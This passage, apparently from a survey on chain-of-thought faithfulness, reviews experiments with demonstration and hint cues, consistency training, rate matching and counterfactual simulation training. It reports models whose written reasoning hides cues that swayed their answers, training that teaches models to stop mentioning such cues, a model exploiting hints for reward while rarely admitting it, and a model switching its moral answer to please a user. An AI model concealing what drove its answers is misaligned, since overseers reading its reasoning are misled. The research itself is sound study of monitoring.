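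All three models recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. In GPT-4, the larger errors led to more explicit repairs and fewer silent ones. In the other two models, most of the increase was in silent repairs. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of repair. These differences fit that conclusion but don't identify the mechanisms.

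A silent repair is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the text no longer explains the answer. If the model reads 32 + 42 = 64 and continues with 74 − 35 = 39, the trace doesn't show where the 74 came from. But this shows only that the answer didn't depend on the 64. The model may have recalculated 74 from the question and then used the 74 it had just written to get 39. The gap also exists only because an experimenter changed the trace. The original, with 74 in both places, may have accurately described how the model reached its answer.

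Jia and Mu accept that frequent bypassing is compatible with faithful reasoning. They also say that a model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, so an overseer learns nothing from reading the trace. Their results don't establish this, because the model wrote more steps after the edited one, and its answer may have depended on those later steps.

The two kinds of repair are also hard to count reliably. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations. Depending on its instructions, it labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of those that had not followed the error as silent bypasses. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of a sample and found fewer explicit corrections than the language model had with its usual instructions.

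Sometimes a model's written reasoning reaches one conclusion and the model gives a different answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found many such cases in five open reasoning models that answer questions about images. They started each model's reasoning with a misleading claim about the image and let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, but many of the answers that were still right came after reasoning that supported a different answer, so they can't have followed from its conclusion. The models that best resisted the misleading claims were also the most inconsistent, so accuracy alone would make their reasoning look more reliable than it was.

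## Do models say so when demonstrations have swayed them?

Editing a reasoning trace can show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the trace omits something else that influenced the answer. Researchers look for omissions by adding a cue to the prompt, meaning a feature that favours one answer without being a good reason for it. If the cue changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the stated reasoning is incomplete. This test gives more direct evidence about faithfulness than planting mistakes in traces or shortening them, because the experimenter knows one cause of the answer and only has to check whether the trace mentions it.

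### Demonstrations that all have the answer "A"

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the correct answer was always "A". Every demonstration still had the correct answer, unlike demonstrations with flipped labels, and the pattern was visible only across several of them. The researchers then looked at new questions whose correct answer was a different letter. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), the pattern led models to write reasoning that justified answering "A".

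Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran their own version with the model and four tasks from their comparison of reasoning layouts. They reordered the options in the demonstrations to create a pattern and adjusted the rationales to match. The pattern lowered accuracy by 7.1 points when the model answered directly, but by only 1.2 points when it used chain of thought. They never saw a reasoning trace mention the pattern.

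The 1.2-point drop may be noise. With factored decomposition, in which the model answers smaller questions in separate prompts, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute that gain to noise. If noise can produce a gain of 2.1 points, it can also produce a loss of 1.2. A trace that doesn't mention the pattern omits a cause of the answer only if the pattern affected that answer, so such traces are weak evidence of unfaithfulness in this experiment.

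Turpin and colleagues had found a larger drop with chain of thought, 4.7 points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Turpin and colleagues used Claude 1.0 and different tasks, and they put all the demonstrations in the user's message instead of laying them out as a conversation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the most important reason is that two of their own four tasks had only two options per question, so leaving out the questions with the correct answer "A" removed half of the questions in those tasks. They advise against comparing the two results directly.

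Chua and colleagues also tried the "always A" test on GPT-3.5 and dropped it because the pattern hardly swayed the model. The test is a well-known example of unfaithful reasoning, but its effect seems small and appears to vary between models.

### Wrong answers and black squares

Chua and colleagues found three other cues in demonstrations that swayed GPT-3.5 much more. None of these demonstrations had rationales, although the model reasoned before answering the new question.

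In the "wrong few-shot" test, one demonstration is the new question itself, labelled with a wrong answer. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any incorrect labels, but doesn't identify which label is incorrect. In the "spurious few-shot squares" test, a black square appears beside the correct option in every demonstration and beside a wrong option in the new question. In the "hindsight" test, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. The right answer depends only on the odds. In the demonstrations, all the good bets won and all the bad ones lost, but in the new question a good bet loses or a bad one wins.

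The table gives the share of answers that matched the cue, before and after training that Chua and colleagues designed to make the model ignore such cues. The last column is for the model before this training.

| Test | Without the cue | With the cue | With the cue, after training | Traces that mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong few-shot | 12.5% | 48.0% | 22.8% | 0 of 46 |
| Squares | 12.5% | 64.2% | 33.7% | 0 of 55 |
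| Hindsight | 13.2% | 47.6% | 38.2% | 0 of 15 |

The cue accounts for roughly 81% of the matching answers on the squares test, or (64.2 − 12.5) / 64.2, and about 74% on the wrong few-shot test. The rest would have occurred anyway. Chua and colleagues found no mention of either cue in the traces they read by hand, so most of those traces must have left out a cause of the answer. The hindsight result is less certain, because even if one trace in ten mentioned that cue, a sample of 15 would contain no mention about a fifth of the time.

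The squares test is the best of the three for studying what a model learns from demonstrations, because a black square means nothing without them. The wrong few-shot test is closer to a user suggesting an answer, because the prompt contains a wrong answer to the same question the model has to solve.

### True steps in an incomplete trace

One question in the wrong few-shot test was about which change is most likely to produce stronger economic growth. The correct option was investment tax credits, but the cue favoured a falling stock of capital goods. In one trace, GPT-3.5 wrote that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in newer technology, and chose that option. In another, it wrote that a falling stock was unlikely to produce growth, but still chose it.

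In the earlier notation, the cue is part of the demonstrations X. In the first trace, the cue seems to have changed the reasoning, through P(r | X, q), and the answer then followed from that reasoning. In the second, it seems to have changed the answer despite the reasoning, through P(a | X, q, r). An answer can therefore depend heavily on the written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't mention what influenced it.

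Chua and colleagues reviewed 363 of GPT-3.5's traces for MMLU questions with various cues. They judged that 27.2% used coherent reasoning to support the cued wrong answer, and that another 24.1% reached it through incoherent reasoning.

Even when a model doesn't mention a cue that swayed it, some of its stated steps may be true. In the first trace, the model also granted that tax credits can stimulate growth, which is true, and it may have used that fact when it compared the options. A cue can influence which facts a model brings up, or how much weight it gives them, even when those facts are true. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude only that a swayed model is "not wholly relying" on its stated reasoning, so the model may still rely on it in part.

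The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the trace a good explanation. Someone reading the coherent trace would think the model chose its answer because of the argument about new technology. They could not tell from the trace that the model might have argued for tax credits if one label in the prompt had been different.

### Training models to ignore the cue

The training method in the table is bias-augmented consistency training. Chua and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 answer questions that contained no cue. They then added a cue to each question and trained the model to give its original response. The training used only one kind of cue, a user's suggestion of an answer, so the model was not trained on the demonstration cues.

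The method reduced the excess of cue-matching answers by 71% on the wrong few-shot test, 59% on squares and 27% on hindsight. Part of this reduction came from the extra training itself, since a control model trained on its own responses to questions without cues also matched the squares less often, 46.7% of the time. Neither kind of training made the model more likely to mention the demonstration cues, and Chua and colleagues found no mention of them in the traces they checked afterwards.

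GPT-3.5 had never mentioned these cues, so training could not make it mention them less. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used two newer models that sometimes mentioned them, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B. They trained the models on a different cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested them on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, with cues that included the wrong few-shot and squares cues.

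After consistency training, both models mentioned the untrained cues much less often, on average, in cases where their answers had moved to the cued option. Imran and colleagues call this "obfuscation". It probably happens because the model learns to reproduce responses it wrote when there was no cue to mention. Training on them penalises any mention of the cue, even an honest admission that it changed the answer.

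Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the choice of answer. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. If p is the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent, each response to the cued question earns

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if that response matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose p is 40% and p₀ is 5%. A response that matches the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The model learns to match the cue less often, and the reward is the same whether or not the trace mentions it.

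The two methods made Llama about equally resistant to untrained cues. GPT OSS became more resistant to them on average with rate matching but not with the older method. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, and it made GPT OSS mention the squares more often. But it made GPT OSS mention the cue used in training less often, so rewarding only the answers doesn't guarantee that a model will keep disclosing its reasons.

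Most of the changed answers probably reflect the cues, but some may be due to chance. The two models answered only 11% to 13% of the test questions correctly before training, so they must have guessed a lot, and a guess can move to the cued option by chance. If chance explained most of the changes, about as many answers should have moved away from that option as towards it, but far fewer did. Imran and colleagues also describe the wrong few-shot test differently, with a wrong answer in every demonstration. That description may be imprecise, because wrong answers alone wouldn't favour one particular wrong option, and they scored moves to a particular one.

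Demonstrations in a prompt can also cause scoring errors. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama models often answered every demonstration before the new question. A program that reads only the first line then records the answer to a demonstration instead. On the squares cue, the untrained Llama model scored 0.065 if such lists counted as no answer, and 0.539 if the calculation left out lists that never reached the new question.

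### Reasoning models

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) applied the squares test to reasoning models. The demonstrations were easy questions the models could already answer, with a black square beside each right option. When a square beside a different option changed a model's answer, the model had to identify the square as a hint in its trace to pass. Reasoning models passed significantly more often than ordinary ones. In one trace, Gemini wrote that its own calculation supported option A but that it was choosing the marked option because the format of the examples called for it. The study also tried a white square, in case the black-square test had appeared in the models' training data.

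Larger studies of reasoning models have mostly put hints in the question. The best-known is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen and colleagues (2025), described here from Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

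Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with similar hints on 498 questions. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of those. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no linear relationship with model size (R² = 0.07).

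How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own 35.5% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and an answer from an illicitly obtained key 79.4%.

The absolute figures depend on how researchers word the hints and judge the traces. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly twice as often as in the earlier test. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second classification of the same traces, which combined keyword rules with three other models as judges, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%.

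A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the final answers are short and leave out much of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not see the hint mentioned.

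These percentages don't carry over to cues in demonstrations, because a hint in the question is usually a statement, such as the professor's opinion, which a trace can repeat. The model would first have to put a pattern across demonstrations into words. The hint in Young's study that most resembles the "always A" test moved the target answer to option A, but no demonstrations made "A" a pattern. It swayed the models least often of the six hint types, in 186 cases, and Young left it out of the comparison between types because the keyword rules could not detect a mention of it.

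Cues in demonstrations may well be harder to report than explicit suggestions, but that can't be the whole reason older models rarely mention cues. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggested answer in only 4% of the traces that Chua and colleagues checked, even though the user had stated it explicitly.

### Teaching models to report influences

If models imitate demonstrations, faithful traces in the prompt might make their own traces more faithful. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had each model write traces for a set of training questions, scored the traces for faithfulness, and used the highest-scoring ones as demonstrations.

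The demonstrations usually raised the faithfulness score of the model's new traces, and the highest-scoring ones raised it more than randomly chosen ones. The exception was Llama 3 on TruthfulQA. However, accuracy often fell, and Ley and colleagues conclude that examples alone cannot produce faithful reasoning without reducing accuracy. They describe the improvements as marginal and say these did not generalise well across benchmarks.

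The score comes from cutting traces short, as Lanham and colleagues did, so it measures only whether the answer depends on the trace. For the question "What is 5!?", a trace that multiplies the numbers and ends with 120 can score well, while one that gives 120 first and then explains it will score badly. High-scoring demonstrations might therefore lead a model to put the result last without making its trace a more accurate account of how it got there. A trace that never mentions an "always A" pattern could also score well. The experiment doesn't show whether faithful demonstrations would make a model mention a cue that had swayed it.

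Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose when a cue in the prompt had affected their answer. A model answers a question with and without the cue. A second model reads the reasoning trace from the cued version and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state whether the cue affected it, and is then trained on the rewritten version. Unlike consistency training, this method doesn't discourage the model from following cues.

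On a set of logical entailment problems, the share of swayed answers that the second model could detect from the trace rose from 12% to 87% after training. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the trained model was not just citing the cue every time. Asking models to describe their reasoning faithfully was much less effective than training them.

An example from Hase and Potts shows that a model can mention a cue without admitting that it influenced the answer. A user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model notes her opinion in its trace but presents "no" as its own moral judgement. Hase and Potts write that this trace doesn't mention her opinion, but the version they print does. After training, the model reasons that eating the doughnut was wrong, then says it will change its answer to fit the user's view. A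 researcher who only searched for a mention of the cue would have counted both traces as faithful.

Hase and Potts also tested Qwen3 models of different sizes with cues that had not appeared in training. They combined the share of swayed answers detected (the recall) with the share of unaffected answers correctly recognised (the specificity):

score = √(recall × specificity)

Before training, models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters produced equally revealing traces, both scoring 35%. After training, the smaller model scored 61% and the larger one 70%.

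The method worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Training raised the largest model's score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. That could matter for edited demonstrations, since a flipped label is evidence against the answer the model would usually give. However, the cues Hase and Potts describe are statements in or beside the question, and it remains to be tested whether a model trained this way would also report a pattern it had picked up from the demonstrations.
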